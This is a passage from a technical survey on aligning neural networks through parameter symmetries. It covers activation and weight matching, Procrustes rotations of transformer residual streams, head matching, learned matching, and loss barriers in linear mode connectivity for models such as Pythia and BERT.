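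The empty share also depends on where on the orbit the model starts. Rescaling the example by 2 turns the weights into (4, 0.5) and the change into (0.06, 0.005). The functions before and after fine-tuning stay the same, but the empty share rises from 50% to 96%. Empty shares therefore cannot be compared directly between rescaled copies of a model.

There seems to be no published measurement of how much of the weight change in a real fine-tuned language model lies along symmetry directions. Counting directions gives a rough reference value. In each layer of the smallest GPT-2, changes of basis inside the heads account for 98,304 independent directions among about 7.1 million weights and biases, and the other continuous symmetries add few more. About 1.4% of the squared length of a small random change would therefore lie along symmetry directions. For gradient descent with small steps, the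 share should be close to zero. Adam's steps are not random, so its share could be higher or lower than 1.4%, but there is little reason to expect it to exceed half in a short run with a low learning rate.

Some groups of weights can still be exceptions. For example, changing GPT-2's key biases has no effect on the function it computes, so their exact gradients are zero. Rounding errors can make the computed gradients slightly nonzero, and Adam can enlarge these errors when it divides by the gradient scale. A comparison of the raw weights could then show changes in the key biases that come only from rounding.

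## Finding the transformation that aligns two models

Alignment, also called re-basin, means applying a parameter symmetry to one model so that its weights or activations match another's as closely as possible. If the two models differ by a known relabelling, applying its inverse to the weights undoes it. Usually the relabelling is unknown, and for two separate training runs there may be no exact one, so one has to estimate a transformation from the models. Methods differ in whether they compare activations, weights or the loss of a merged model, and in which symmetries they search.

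### Matching units by their activations

Activation matching needs both models and a set of shared inputs. One runs the models on the inputs and records the activations of a layer with d hidden units. For n inputs, this gives two d × n matrices, Z_A and Z_B, with one row per unit. The method then looks for the permutation P that minimizes the squared distance between Z_A and PZ_B. Reordering rows doesn't change their lengths, so this is the same as maximizing

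C[1, π(1)] + C[2, π(2)] + … + C[d, π(d)], where C = Z_A Z_Bᵀ

and π(i) is the unit of model B assigned to unit i of model A.

Networks A and B from the first section show how this works. On the inputs 0.5 and 2, A's units have the activations (0.5, 2) and (0.5, 0), and B's have (2, 0) and (0.5, 2). Their inner products are

| | B's unit 1 | B's unit 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A's unit 1 | 1 | 4.25 |
| A's unit 2 | 1 | 0.25 |

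Keeping the order of B's units gives a score of 1 + 0.25 = 1.25, and swapping them gives 4.25 + 1 = 5.25, so the method finds the swap. A permutation can't undo the rescaling, but comparing the matched units gives the factor needed to undo it. The activations of B's unit 1 are four times those of A's unit 2, which matches the factor used to construct B.

Two units may have the same highest-scoring partner, so matching each unit to its own best partner does not work in general. Suppose the first row of C is (0.9, 0.8) and the second is (0.8, 0.1). Taking the largest entry first gives a total of 0.9 + 0.1 = 1.0, but the other assignment gives 0.8 + 0.8 = 1.6. Finding the best total is a linear assignment problem, which the Hungarian algorithm solves exactly in a number of steps that grows with the cube of the number of units. This makes a layer with thousands of units manageable, even though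 it has far too many orderings to check one by one.

In *Git Re-Basin*, Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa (2022) derived this version of the method from least-squares regression and found that correlations work as well as inner products. The layers can be matched independently, and a single pass over the data produces all the activations.

The inputs must activate the units and distinguish them from one another. A unit that outputs zero on every input has a row of zeros, so it matches every unit equally well, and the method can confuse two units that respond almost identically. Sweeney shows that if the best total exceeds the second best by a margin m, errors smaller than m/(2d) in the entries of C cannot change the assignment.

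### Why signs matter

RMSNorm streams, tanh units and the value branch of SwiGLU units all allow sign flips, so a coordinate's true partner may be its negative. Suppose that two coordinates in each of two models have these correlations:

| | B's coordinate 1 | B's coordinate 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A's coordinate 1 | −0.9 | 0.1 |
| A's coordinate 2 | 0.2 | −0.8 |

Each coordinate of A is close to the negative of the coordinate with the same number in B. Matching on signed values gives a score of −1.7 for keeping the order and 0.3 for swapping, so it pairs the wrong coordinates. With absolute values, the scores are 1.7 and 0.3, so matching correctly keeps the order. The chosen entries are both negative, so both coordinates of B need a sign flip.

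Absolute values follow from the squared distance. If u and v are the activations of two coordinates and s is 1 or −1, then

|u − sv|² = |u|² + |v|² − 2s(u · v).

The best s is the sign of u · v, which makes the last term −2|u · v|, so we don't have to search the 2^d sign patterns separately.

Sweeney proves that if coordinates are uncorrelated and at least two true signs are negative, signed matching finds only the coordinates with positive signs, however many inputs it uses. A true partner with a negative sign is the lowest entry in its row, below all the entries near zero, so signed matching doesn't select it. With random signs, this limits recovery to about half of the coordinates. Sweeney also applied known signed permutations to language models with 7 and 8 billion parameters and tried to recover them from activations. Signed matching recovered 49.4% to 49.9% of the permutation, and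 absolute matching recovered 100%. For exact copies, between 22 and 500 tokens of text were enough for full recovery, depending on the model.

Using absolute values would be a mistake for plain ReLU and GELU units, which don't allow sign flips. It could pair units that respond in opposite ways, and no symmetry relates such units.

The algorithm returns a complete matching even when the two models' activations do not correspond. When Sweeney shuffled the tokens to break that correspondence, the fitted map still flipped the signs of about 49.7% of the coordinates. Many sign flips in a fitted map are therefore not evidence that the models actually differ by sign flips, and one has to test the map on inputs that were not used to fit it.

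### Matching units by their weights

Weight matching, the best-known method in *Git Re-Basin*, needs no data. It rests on the idea that two units with similar incoming and outgoing weights probably do similar jobs. For a network with two hidden layers, let A₁, A₂ and A₃ be the weight matrices of one model and B₁, B₂ and B₃ those of the other. Minimizing the distance between the weights is the same as choosing permutations P₁ and P₂ to maximize

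⟨A₁, P₁B₁⟩ + ⟨A₂, P₂B₂P₁ᵀ⟩ + ⟨A₃, B₃P₂ᵀ⟩,

where ⟨ , ⟩ multiplies corresponding entries of two matrices and adds up the products.

With one hidden layer, there is only one permutation to find, and the task is again a linear assignment problem. With two hidden layers, the middle term depends on both P₁ and P₂, so the best choice of each depends on the other. Ainsworth and colleagues proved that this joint problem is NP-hard, so no algorithm solves every case in polynomial time unless P = NP.

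An extreme case shows why. Let A₁ and A₃ be zero, and let A₂ have a k × k block of ones and zeros elsewhere. Let B₂ have a row for each person in a group and a column for each film, with a 1 where the person likes the film and a 0 otherwise. The score then counts the ones in the k rows and k columns of B₂ that the permutations move onto the block. It can reach k² only if some k people all like the same k films, and deciding whether such a group exists is a standard NP-complete problem. Trained weights don't look like this, so the theorem doesn't rule out good results in practice, but it does explain why practical methods have to use an approximate search.

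Ainsworth and colleagues search by coordinate descent:

1. Start with every permutation equal to the identity.
2. Pick a hidden layer and hold the permutations of all other layers fixed.
3. Solve the linear assignment problem for that layer.
4. Repeat with the other layers, in random order, until nothing changes.

For the first hidden layer, the similarity matrix in step 3 is A₁B₁ᵀ + A₂ᵀP₂B₂. The first term compares incoming weights and the second compares outgoing weights. The procedure always stops, because no step can lower the score and the number of permutations is finite. It usually takes seconds to a few minutes.

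It may stop in the wrong place. Take a network with one input, two hidden layers of two units each, one output and no biases. The first-layer weights are 2 and 1, each first-layer unit feeds only the second-layer unit with the same number, with weight 3, and the output weights are 2 and 1. The second model is a copy with both hidden layers reversed, so its first-layer and output weights are 1 and 2, while its middle matrix is the same. The possible scores are

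| Layers of the copy that one reverses | Score |
|---|---|
| Neither | 4 + 18 + 4 = 26 |
| First only | 5 + 0 + 4 = 9 |
| Second only | 4 + 0 + 5 = 9 |
| Both | 5 + 18 + 5 = 28 |

Reversing both layers makes the weights identical. But coordinate descent starts with neither reversed, and changing either layer alone lowers the score from 26 to 9. It therefore stops immediately without aligning the weights, even though the two networks compute the same function. If it started with the first layer already reversed, updating the second layer next would find the perfect match, but updating the first would undo the reversal and return the score to 26.

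Horioka, Chiba and Uranishi (2026), in *Progressive Permutation Alignment with Temperature-Controlled Spectral Sharpening*, criticize weight matching for this dependence on the starting point and the order of layers. Weight matching makes a hard assignment at every step, so an early mistake affects the layers matched later. Their method works from input to output and starts with a blend of the assignment and the underlying similarities. Over a few rounds it reduces the blend to the assignment alone, then refines the result with ordinary weight matching. They tested it on small networks and networks that encode 3D scenes, but not on language models, and found that it lowered the loss barrier between independently trained models.

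Ainsworth and colleagues list cases where their methods failed to make two models mergeable, including narrow networks, networks early in training and ConvNeXt image models, which have few permutation symmetries. These failures are hard to interpret because the search may have missed a permutation that would have worked, or there may have been none to find.

### One rotation for the residual stream

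Matching the residual streams of two transformers is easier in one respect, because the best rotation has an exact formula. Any rotation is allowed once we fold the normalization gains and remove the mean.

One first collects vectors that live in the stream's coordinates: token embeddings, rows of the matrices that read from the stream and columns of the matrices that write to it. Stacking them as rows gives a matrix R_A for one model and R_B for the other. Rotating model B by U turns R_B into R_BUᵀ, so the task is to find the orthogonal U that minimizes

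|R_A − R_BUᵀ|².

This is the orthogonal Procrustes problem. As before, the lengths don't depend on U, so one maximizes ⟨R_A, R_BUᵀ⟩ instead. Let C = R_AᵀR_B, and let C = XΣYᵀ be its singular value decomposition, where X and Y are orthogonal and Σ is diagonal with nonnegative entries σ₁, σ₂ and so on. The quantity to maximize is then

σ₁Q₁₁ + σ₂Q₂₂ + …, where Q = YᵀUᵀX.

Q is orthogonal, so none of its entries exceeds 1. The maximum occurs when Q is the identity, which gives U = XYᵀ.

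For example, suppose that R_A has the rows (2, 0) and (0, 1), and that model B is a copy rotated by 90 degrees, with the rows (0, 2) and (−1, 0). Then C is

| | Column 1 | Column 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 0 | 4 |
| Row 2 | −1 | 0 |

Its singular values are 4 and 1. Replacing both with 1 gives the matrix U with rows (0, 1) and (−1, 0), which turns B's vectors back into A's. The formula recovers the rotation for any exactly rotated copy, as long as the collected vectors span the whole stream. Li and Shen also fit the stream's scale, calculated as ⟨R_A, R_BUᵀ⟩ divided by |R_B|².

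The formula gives the best rotation for a particular pairing of rows. If both models use the same vocabulary, their token embeddings are already paired, but the rows for hidden units and heads still have to be matched. We can therefore alternate between matching hidden units and heads under the current rotation and using those matches to improve the rotation. In small image transformers, Theus and colleagues found that the loss barrier fell over about five such rounds. When they allowed only permutations of the stream, further rounds didn't significantly improve the result.

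A general rotation mixes coordinates, which makes it harder to follow a single coordinate from one model to the other. Sweeney shows how to find the signed permutation nearest to a rotation U by solving the assignment problem on the absolute values of U's entries and keeping the signs of the chosen entries. The average absolute value of the chosen entries measures how close U is to a signed permutation. For a plane rotation by 10 degrees, it is about 0.98. For 45 degrees, it is about 0.71, and two assignments tie, so no signed permutation summarizes the rotation well.

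### Matching attention heads

Matching heads takes two steps, because one has to pair the heads before aligning the coordinates inside each pair.

An attention layer stacks the query rows of all its heads in one matrix, so matching the rows freely can mix rows from different heads. Rinaldi, Capitani and colleagues (2025) call this error head contamination in *Update Your Transformer to the Latest Release*. If each head has two rows, the scores of head 1 come from q₁k₁ + q₂k₂, and those of head 2 from q₃k₃ + q₄k₄. Exchanging rows 2 and 3 gives one head the scores q₁k₁ + q₃k₃, which neither original head computed. Softmax acts on each head's scores separately, so no later matrix can undo the change.

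After rotating model B's residual stream to match model A's, Theus and colleagues score each pairing of head i of A with head j of B by adding the squared distance between their QK products to the squared distance between their OV products. With 12 heads, this gives a 12 × 12 matrix of scores, and the Hungarian algorithm finds the one-to-one pairing with the lowest total score. Changes of basis inside the heads don't affect the scores.

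Rinaldi and colleagues instead compare the singular values of the heads' query, key and value matrices. Rotating the stream doesn't change singular values, so this works without aligning the streams first. But they measure how strongly a matrix acts and not in which directions, so two heads that respond to entirely different information can have the same singular values. Doubling a head's queries and halving its keys also changes the singular values, but not the products.

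Pairing the heads does not make their raw matrices comparable. The value matrices of two matched heads may still differ by an invertible matrix T. If B's head is an exact copy of A's, least squares recovers T from the two value matrices:

T = W_V^A (W_V^B)ᵀ (W_V^B (W_V^B)ᵀ)⁻¹.

For models that match only approximately, one can restrict T to rotations and fit the value and output matrices together. This is another Procrustes problem, now with the D × D matrix

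W_V^A (W_V^B)ᵀ + (W_O^A)ᵀ W_O^B.

Queries and keys work the same way if the model has no RoPE. With RoPE, the symmetry group that Tran and colleagues derived allows only a rotation and a scaling in each plane. Pairing heads by the plain QK product can then wrongly match heads that use different planes, and the permutations that Rinaldi and colleagues apply inside heads would generally change what the model computes.

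Tran and colleagues point out that Theus and colleagues left out the symmetries inside heads. Comparing matrix products makes these symmetries irrelevant for pairing heads, but they still matter for averaging or subtracting the raw matrices. Li and Shen align the inside of each head. When they removed the value-output part of this step for Pythia-160M, a language model with 160 million parameters, the loss barrier roughly doubled.

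### Training the transformation

The methods so far try to make weights or activations similar and never check how well a mixture of the two models works. Learned matching optimizes the mixture directly. Theus and colleagues start from the weight-matching solution and repeat these steps:

1. Apply the current permutations and rotation to model B.
2. Draw a random number λ between 0.4 and 0.6, and form a model whose weights are λ times A's plus 1 − λ times those of the transformed B.
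3. Compute that model's loss on a batch of training data.
4. Adjust the permutations and the rotation to lower the loss, leaving the original weights of A and B alone.

A permutation can't change gradually, so the method stores an unrestricted matrix for each one. It uses the nearest permutation to compute the loss, then applies the resulting gradient to the unrestricted matrix as if it hadn't been rounded. *Git Re-Basin* had already based its third and most compute-intensive method on this trick, called a straight-through estimator. For the rotation, a singular value decomposition gives the nearest orthogonal matrix, and the gradient through this step can be computed exactly.

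In small image transformers, training that began from weight matching removed the loss barrier within one or two passes over the data, while training that began from the identity still left a barrier after 15. Theus and colleagues also found that training left the permutations of heads and hidden units essentially the same and made a small correction to the rotation of the stream, mostly turning planes by less than 45 degrees. Weight matching had therefore already found essentially the right permutations, but only an approximate rotation.

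Dual learned matching, from Li and Shen, trains a transformation for each of the two models. This adds no freedom over transforming only one. Suppose we rotate A's stream by U_A and B's by U_B, then average the weights. Rotating the averaged model by U_Aᵀ doesn't change its function, and the result is the same model we would get by leaving A alone, rotating B by U_AᵀU_B, and averaging. Even so, for Pythia-160M the dual version reduced the loss barrier from 0.27 to 0.18, so the benefit must come from easier optimization.

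Li and Shen keep the permutations fixed, since training them changed no assignments, and write each rotation as

U = (I + K)(I − K)⁻¹, where Kᵀ = −K.

This formula, the Cayley transform, gives an orthogonal matrix for every such K, so the optimizer can change K without leaving the set of exact symmetries. In two dimensions, K has one free number t, and U rotates the plane by 2 · arctan(t). Setting t to 1 gives a rotation of 90 degrees, but no finite t gives 180. Li and Shen multiply by a fixed matrix of signs, chosen at the start, to reach the rotations that the formula misses. For the changes of basis inside heads, they multiply a rotation of this kind by a positive definite matrix, which stretches space and is always invertible.

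Learned matching takes more compute than the other methods. For Pythia models with up to 1.4 billion parameters, Li and Shen trained the transformations on about 410 million tokens, counting repeats. For models with about 7 billion parameters, they used four GPUs for roughly a day.

The objective also has a drawback for model diffing. A low loss for the mixture shows that the two models can be averaged in these coordinates, but it doesn't show that each unit or direction is matched to its true counterpart. Theus and colleagues cite an argument by Ito and colleagues that methods trained on the loss may overfit to one pair of models. When two models are each aligned to a third, they are more likely to match each other as well if the alignment used weight matching.

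### Composing matches along a training run

Consecutive checkpoints of a training run are far more alike than the first and last, so they should be easier to match. Someone who has saved the checkpoints can align the first with the last by matching each one to the next and multiplying the resulting permutations. To compare two fine-tuned versions of one base model, they can match checkpoints from the first version back to the base, then forward to the second.

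Sweeney tested this on nine fine-tuning runs each of Qwen2.5-1.5B and Llama-3.2-1B, using three datasets and three random seeds. At the start of each run, Sweeney applied a random signed permutation to the base model's stream and recorded it, so the correct answer was known. With checkpoints every two steps, linking two runs of 1,500 steps took 1,502 matches, while matching the final checkpoints directly took one. The table gives the share of coordinates recovered, averaged over 18 pairs of runs.

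| Model | Training steps | Direct match of final checkpoints | Composed matches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 200 | 61.3% | 96.2% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1,500 | 60.3% | 91.1% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 200 | 70.8% | 88.6% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 1,500 | 70.3% | 66.9% |

For Qwen, composing clearly outperformed direct matching on average, but the result depended on the pair. Direct matching after 1,500 steps recovered only 43.9% between runs with different seeds, but it recovered 76.8% between runs that differed only in their dataset and beat composing in six of those nine pairs.

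The order reversed for Llama because composing matches carries every mistake forward. In the worst run, 728 of 750 matches were perfect, but two of the others, at steps 308 to 310 and 314 to 316, misplaced 1,901 and 2,017 of the 2,048 coordinates. Nearly all the later matches were correct, but they started from scrambled coordinates, and by step 1,500 only 0.29% of the coordinates were in the right place. Such a failure is easy to detect, since two fine-tuning steps are very unlikely to reorder almost the whole stream.

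Training in this experiment never moved a coordinate from its slot, so the permutation recorded at the start would have matched 100% of the coordinates correctly in every case. Composing is therefore useful only when that permutation is unknown. Direct matching can fail even when the models share a base and every coordinate has an exact counterpart. Under those conditions, it misplaced about 40% of Qwen's coordinates.

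When the correct matches are unknown, one can still test them for consistency around a loop of models. Matching model A to B, B to C and C back to A should return every coordinate to its original position and sign. Sweeney proves that a set of matches fits a single common labelling exactly when every loop passes this test. Passing doesn't prove the labelling is correct, and a chain of checkpoints has no loops to test.

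### Exact symmetries and soft matches

Some methods let a unit partially match several units in the other model. They replace the permutation with a soft permutation, a matrix of nonnegative numbers in which every row and every column adds up to one. This makes the search continuous and can capture cases where several units in one model together do what a single unit does in the other, but applying a soft permutation to a model's weights generally changes the function it computes.

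For network A, the most extreme soft permutation has all four entries equal to 0.5. Applying it averages the two units (1, 0, 2) and (−1, 1, 3), so both become (0, 0.5, 2.5). The new network outputs 2.5 for every input, while the original outputs 4 at x = 2. The function changes for the same reason it does when hidden units are rotated. Splitting a ReLU unit in two preserves the function exactly, although it also matches one unit to several.

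Theus and colleagues found that soft permutations often improve the model halfway between two others, but the transformed model no longer computes its original function. Training on mixtures along the whole line between the two models brings the transformed model closer to the original but reduces the improvement at the midpoint. For merging, a better midpoint can justify changing the function. In a diff, the change that the alignment introduced would be mixed up with the difference between the models.

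| Method | Data needed | What it searches | Quality of the match | Keeps the function exact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation matching | Shared inputs | Permutations, with signs where allowed | Best for each layer on those inputs | Yes |
| Weight matching | None | Permutations of hidden units | Can stop at a poor match | Yes |
| Procrustes | None if it compares weights | Rotations of the stream or of a head | Best for the given pairing of rows | Yes, after folding gains and removing the mean |
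| Head matching by products | None | Order of heads, then bases inside them | Depends on the stream rotation | Yes, with RoPE's limits inside heads |
| Learned matching | Training data | Permutations and one stream rotation | Depends on the start | Yes |
| Dual learned matching | Training data | Rotation, scale and head bases, with permutations fixed | Depends on the start | Yes |
| Composed matches | Shared inputs and saved checkpoints | Signed permutations of an RMSNorm stream | One bad step spoils the rest | Yes |
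| Soft permutations | Usually training data | Mixtures of units | Can improve the merged model | No |

An alignment can preserve a model's function exactly and still match the wrong coordinates. For example, a signed permutation that misplaces 40% of an RMSNorm stream's coordinates leaves the model's outputs unchanged. Comparing outputs before and after alignment can therefore reveal a soft match or a coding error, but not incorrectly paired coordinates.

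## Linear mode connectivity as a test of alignment

Unchanged outputs don't show that an alignment has paired the right units, so researchers need another test. They usually average the weights of the two aligned models and measure the loss of the resulting model. For networks A and B from the first section, the aligned average is network A. Separate training runs never match that well, so researchers measure the largest rise in loss along the straight line between the two models' weights.

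### Measuring the barrier

Let L be the loss on a fixed dataset, and let θ_A and θ_B be the weights of the two models. Entezari, Sedghi and colleagues (2021), in *The Role of Permutation Invariance in Linear Mode Connectivity of Neural Networks*, define the loss barrier as the largest value, for λ between 0 and 1, of

L((1 − λ)θ_A + λθ_B) − [(1 − λ)L(θ_A) + λL(θ_B)].

The bracket is the height of a straight line drawn between the two endpoint losses. Other papers follow *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues, 2019) and subtract the mean of the endpoint losses instead. The two baselines agree when the endpoint losses are equal. If the losses are 1 and 3 and the loss rises evenly between them, the barrier is 0 against the line and 3 − 2 = 1 against the mean. A base model and its fine-tune can have very different losses on the fine-tuning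 data. The line is the better baseline for comparing them, because subtracting the mean would give a positive barrier even if the loss fell steadily from one model to the other.

Two models are linearly mode connected if the barrier is close to zero, and how close is a matter of convention. Frankle and colleagues measured classification error instead of loss and counted models as connected if the error rose by less than 2 percentage points. Researchers estimate the maximum from a sample of points on the line. Frankle and colleagues tested 30 values of λ, while Entezari and colleagues used only the midpoint after checking that this made almost no difference.

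A language model's loss is the logarithm of its perplexity, so a barrier of 0.18 means a perplexity about 20% above the endpoints' level, and a barrier of 6.28 means one more than 500 times that level.

### The permutation conjecture

Frankle and colleagues tested connectivity without aligning the networks. They trained an image classifier for k steps, made two copies and finished training each copy with the data in a different order. When they split the copies at the start of training, the error on the line between the finished networks rose to the level of random guessing for every network except a small one for handwritten digits. Splitting later gave connected networks. For ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, 2,000 steps of shared training, about 3% of the run, were enough. ResNet-50 on ImageNet, a much larger photograph collection, needed about 20%. For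 two of the networks, they also trained the copies for a full-length run after the split and got the same results, so the shorter training after a later split does not explain the connectivity.

Networks trained separately from different random starts usually have high barriers between them. Entezari and colleagues conjectured that these barriers exist only because the networks' hidden units are in different orders. They proposed that, for wide enough networks, one can permute the hidden units of most solutions found by stochastic gradient descent (SGD) so that no barrier remains between any two of them. They left out rescaling because SGD tends to balance the norms of incoming and outgoing weights.

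Their support for the conjecture was mostly indirect, because nobody can search all permutations. They trained more than 3,000 networks and compared the barriers between independent solutions with the barriers between randomly permuted copies of a single solution. Both sets varied with width, depth and dataset in similar ways, as one would expect if independent solutions were roughly permuted copies of each other. They also proved the conjecture for very wide networks with one hidden layer, but only at random initialization.

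*Simultaneous linear connectivity of neural networks modulo permutation* (2024) distinguishes stronger and weaker versions of the conjecture. The weak version allows a different permutation for every pair of networks, and most experiments test only this. In the informal statement by Entezari and colleagues, each network gets one permutation that works for all pairs at once, which would put a whole collection of models into common coordinates. Their formal statement instead requires the permuted copy of one network to connect linearly to every other network, with those networks left unpermuted. Those networks include the original of the permuted copy, so any two networks would be connected, without permuting either, by a path of two straight low-loss segments that meet at the permuted copy of one of them.

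It is much easier to connect two solutions by some path than by a straight line. *Understanding Mode Connectivity via Parameter Space Symmetry* (2025) studies linear networks, which have no nonlinear function between layers. In a two-layer network with invertible square weight matrices, invertible changes of basis relate all the zero-loss settings. These changes form two disconnected families, one with positive determinants and one with negative. Swapping two hidden units reverses the sign of the determinant, so a permutation can always bring two solutions into the same connected piece. But the path within that piece may have to curve. With one hidden unit and the target uv = 1, the weights (2, 0.5) and (0.5, 2) lie on the same curve of perfect solutions, but their midpoint (1.25, 1.25) gives uv = 1.5625.

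*Git Re-Basin* gives the best-known direct evidence. After weight matching, two independently trained ResNets on CIFAR-10 had no barrier between them if the networks were wide enough. At the standard width a barrier remained, and it shrank as the layers widened. On ImageNet, the paper's methods reduced the barrier by 67%. The paper also constructs a pair of networks that no permutation can connect. Their weights did not come from SGD, so the example does not contradict the conjecture, but it shows that connectivity depends on which solutions training finds as well as on the architecture.

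In *Analyzing the Role of Permutation Invariance in Linear Mode Connectivity*, Zhan, Li and Wu give a theoretical analysis of two-layer ReLU networks trained to imitate another network. They find that as width grows, the barrier left after permutation falls, rises and falls again, a pattern known as double descent.

### Why averages of deep networks lose their signal

Part of the barrier in deep networks comes from averaging itself. *REPAIR* (Jordan, Sedghi and colleagues, 2022) measured how much each hidden unit's activation varied across inputs and found that this variance shrank layer by layer in averaged networks. In a 35-layer averaged network for handwritten digits, the final layers' activations were almost constant, so its output barely depended on the input.

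The cause is imperfect correlation between matched units. Let X₁ and X₂ be the inputs to the nonlinear function at two matched first-layer units, with equal variance V and correlation ρ. In the averaged network this input is (X₁ + X₂)/2, and its variance is

(V + V + 2ρV)/4 = V(1 + ρ)/2.

Perfectly matched units have ρ = 1 and lose no variance. Jordan and colleagues found a typical correlation of about 0.4 after matching, which leaves about 70% of the variance. The formula is exact only for the first layer, but if every layer lost 30%, less than 3% would remain after ten layers.

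The REPAIR correction rescales and shifts each unit in the averaged network so that its mean and standard deviation lie between those of the two originals. It needs only about 5,000 training examples and does not change which units are paired. For two ResNet-18 networks with 95.5% accuracy on CIFAR-10, it raised the accuracy of the aligned average from 66.0% to 94.1%. For ResNet-50 on ImageNet, it raised accuracy from below 1% to 56.5%, about 20 percentage points below the originals.

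This also resolved a conflict between earlier results. In 2020, Sidak Pal Singh and Martin Jaggi had used a more flexible alignment method but reached only 77% accuracy at the midpoint between two ResNets, while Ainsworth and colleagues later reported no barrier. Jordan and colleagues traced the difference to normalization. Standard ResNets use BatchNorm, which scales and shifts each unit by fixed amounts after training, so the shrinkage builds up with depth. Ainsworth and colleagues had replaced it with LayerNorm, which recomputes the scale for every input and so partly reverses the shrinkage. For ResNet-20 networks eight times the usual width, the average of the aligned networks reached 90.3% accuracy with LayerNorm and 32.3% with BatchNorm. REPAIR raised these to 93.2% and 94.4%, respectively.

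A corrected average is no longer on the straight line between the two models, so these results support the conjecture only in a weaker form. They also make barriers from different architectures hard to compare. Per-unit rescaling could fix any extra misalignment in the BatchNorm networks relative to the LayerNorm ones.

### Independently trained transformers

Transformers have symmetries beyond permutations, and aligning them with permutations alone leaves substantial barriers. Theus and colleagues trained small image transformers and small GPT-2-style language models from different random starts. The table gives the barriers between the trained models. The permutation-only version of learned matching can reorder the residual stream but not rotate it.

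| Method | Images, CIFAR-10 | Images, CIFAR-100 | Text, GPT-2 style |
|---|---|---|---|
| No alignment | 1.69 | 2.46 | 4.35 |
| Activation matching | 1.27 | 2.11 | 4.04 |
| Weight matching | 0.36 | 0.69 | 1.57 |
| Learned matching, permutations only | 0.45 | 0.53 | 1.58 |
| Learned matching | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.41 |

Li and Shen applied the test to public language models in 2026. Each Pythia model has two versions, one trained on the original text collection and one on a copy with duplicates removed. The table gives the barriers between the two versions on WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles. The row for added symmetries shows the barriers after also changing the bases inside attention heads, and the last row shows them after dual learned matching.

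| Method | Pythia-160M | Pythia-410M | Pythia-1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No alignment | 6.28 | 4.99 | 4.60 |
| Weight matching | 6.04 | 5.65 | 4.75 |
| Learned matching | 0.39 | 0.57 | 0.42 |
| Learned matching with added symmetries | 0.27 | 0.44 | 0.28 |
| Dual matching | 0.18 | 0.37 | 0.23 |

Weight matching, which had worked well on wide ResNets, hardly helped here and raised two of the three barriers. Nearly all the improvement came from training the transformation on text.

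The perplexities show what the remaining barriers mean in practice.

| Model | Two endpoints | Highest on the line, no alignment | Highest on the line, dual matching | Remaining barrier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 71.3 and 64.7 | 36,100 | 82.5 | 0.18 |
| Pythia-1B | 17.7 and 17.6 | 1,760 | 22.3 | 0.23 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 13.2 and 13.0 | 558 | 15.7 | 0.18 |
| OLMo-7B | 10.8 and 11.6 | 36,400 | 51.8 | 1.53 |

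(The paper's formula subtracts the mean of the endpoint losses, but its figures fit the line baseline better. For Pythia-160M, these perplexities give 0.18 against the line and 0.19 against the mean.)

With a barrier of 0.18, the worst mixture of the two 6.9-billion-parameter models predicts WikiText only about as well as the better version of Pythia-1.4B, whose perplexity is 15.9. The worst mixture of the two 1B models does about as well as an ordinary Pythia-410M. For OLMo-7B, a model from a different developer, the perplexity at the worst point is more than four times that of either endpoint. Li and Shen suggest that training data, initialization and optimization may explain why OLMo is harder to connect, but they don't test these explanations. They also don't state whether the two versions of each Pythia model started from the same random weights. If they did, that could make the test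 easier.

Also in 2026, Tran and colleagues reported a more negative result. They took trained transformers, reset some of the weights to random values and retrained only those weights with different seeds. When they reset just the first attention layer, the retrained models were connected after alignment on every dataset they tried. When they reset all the attention and MLP blocks, connectivity appeared only on small datasets. It did not appear on ImageNet or on three large text collections, including WikiText-103, even after they tried many orders of the attention heads and several seeds.

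These findings conflict less than they seem to. Tran and colleagues matched heads, the bases inside heads and hidden units by comparing weights, without using data. Li and Shen also started from weight matching, but then trained the transformation on text. Weight matching alone gave them results close to those with no alignment, so they would probably have found no connectivity for Pythia either if they had used only the weights. Tran and colleagues acknowledge that their failures can't rule out connectivity, because there is no general way to certify that a matching is the best.

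So far, exact symmetries have brought some independently trained language models close to linear connectivity on one kind of text, but finding those symmetries takes a long optimization. Nobody has shown a zero barrier between large language models trained from separate random starts.

### When a barrier remains

A barrier between two aligned models can result from poor alignment, even if the models work the same way inside. In the Pythia-160M results, the barrier was 6.04 after weight matching and 0.18 after dual matching. Neither method changed what the models compute, so almost all of the 6.04 came from poor alignment.

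Omitting a single symmetry can have the same effect. In six-layer transformers where only the first attention layer had been retrained, Tran and colleagues compared their full method with a version that reordered the heads but did not align the bases inside them. The full method left 7% to 11% of the original barrier, depending on the dataset and the position encoding, while the reduced version left 41% to 96%.

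Even with perfect knowledge of the usual symmetries, a barrier between two networks doesn't prove that they compute different functions. Networks C and D from the section on hidden units agree on every input, but averaging their weights produces a network with constant output, so there is a barrier between them. Training is unlikely to produce such a pair.

Two studies nonetheless found barriers that correspond to differences in mechanism. *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies* (Juneja, Bansal and colleagues, 2022) examined many fine-tuned copies of BERT. All started from the same pretrained weights, and their fine-tuning differed only in the order of the training data and the starting values of the small output layer. The task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another. Models can do well on ordinary test data by checking whether the two sentences share words,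 but this fails on pairs such as "the dog scared the cat" and "the cat scared the dog". A diagnostic set called HANS consists of such pairs.

Juneja and colleagues took the five models with the best scores on the word-overlap part of HANS and the five with the worst, and measured the loss on ordinary test data along the line between the weights of each pair. Models from the same set of five connected well, but the loss usually rose between a good model and a poor one. They then grouped all the models without using the HANS scores, based on a version of the barrier that takes the highest rise on any part of the line. The groups predicted the HANS scores much better than the sharpness of each model's minimum did. Models near the middle of a group moved further into it as fine-tuning continued. The same pattern appeared in duplicate-question detection, where the diagnostic set used scrambled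 word order.

Poor alignment is unlikely to explain the barrier, because all the models came from one checkpoint and fine-tuning usually leaves each unit in its original position. It is harder to rule out that the barrier partly reflects how well the models had learned the task, since the groups also differed in their scores on ordinary test data. Earlier work on images had suggested that models fine-tuned from the same checkpoint are always connected, but some of the models in these text experiments were not, so connectivity cannot be assumed for fine-tunes in general.

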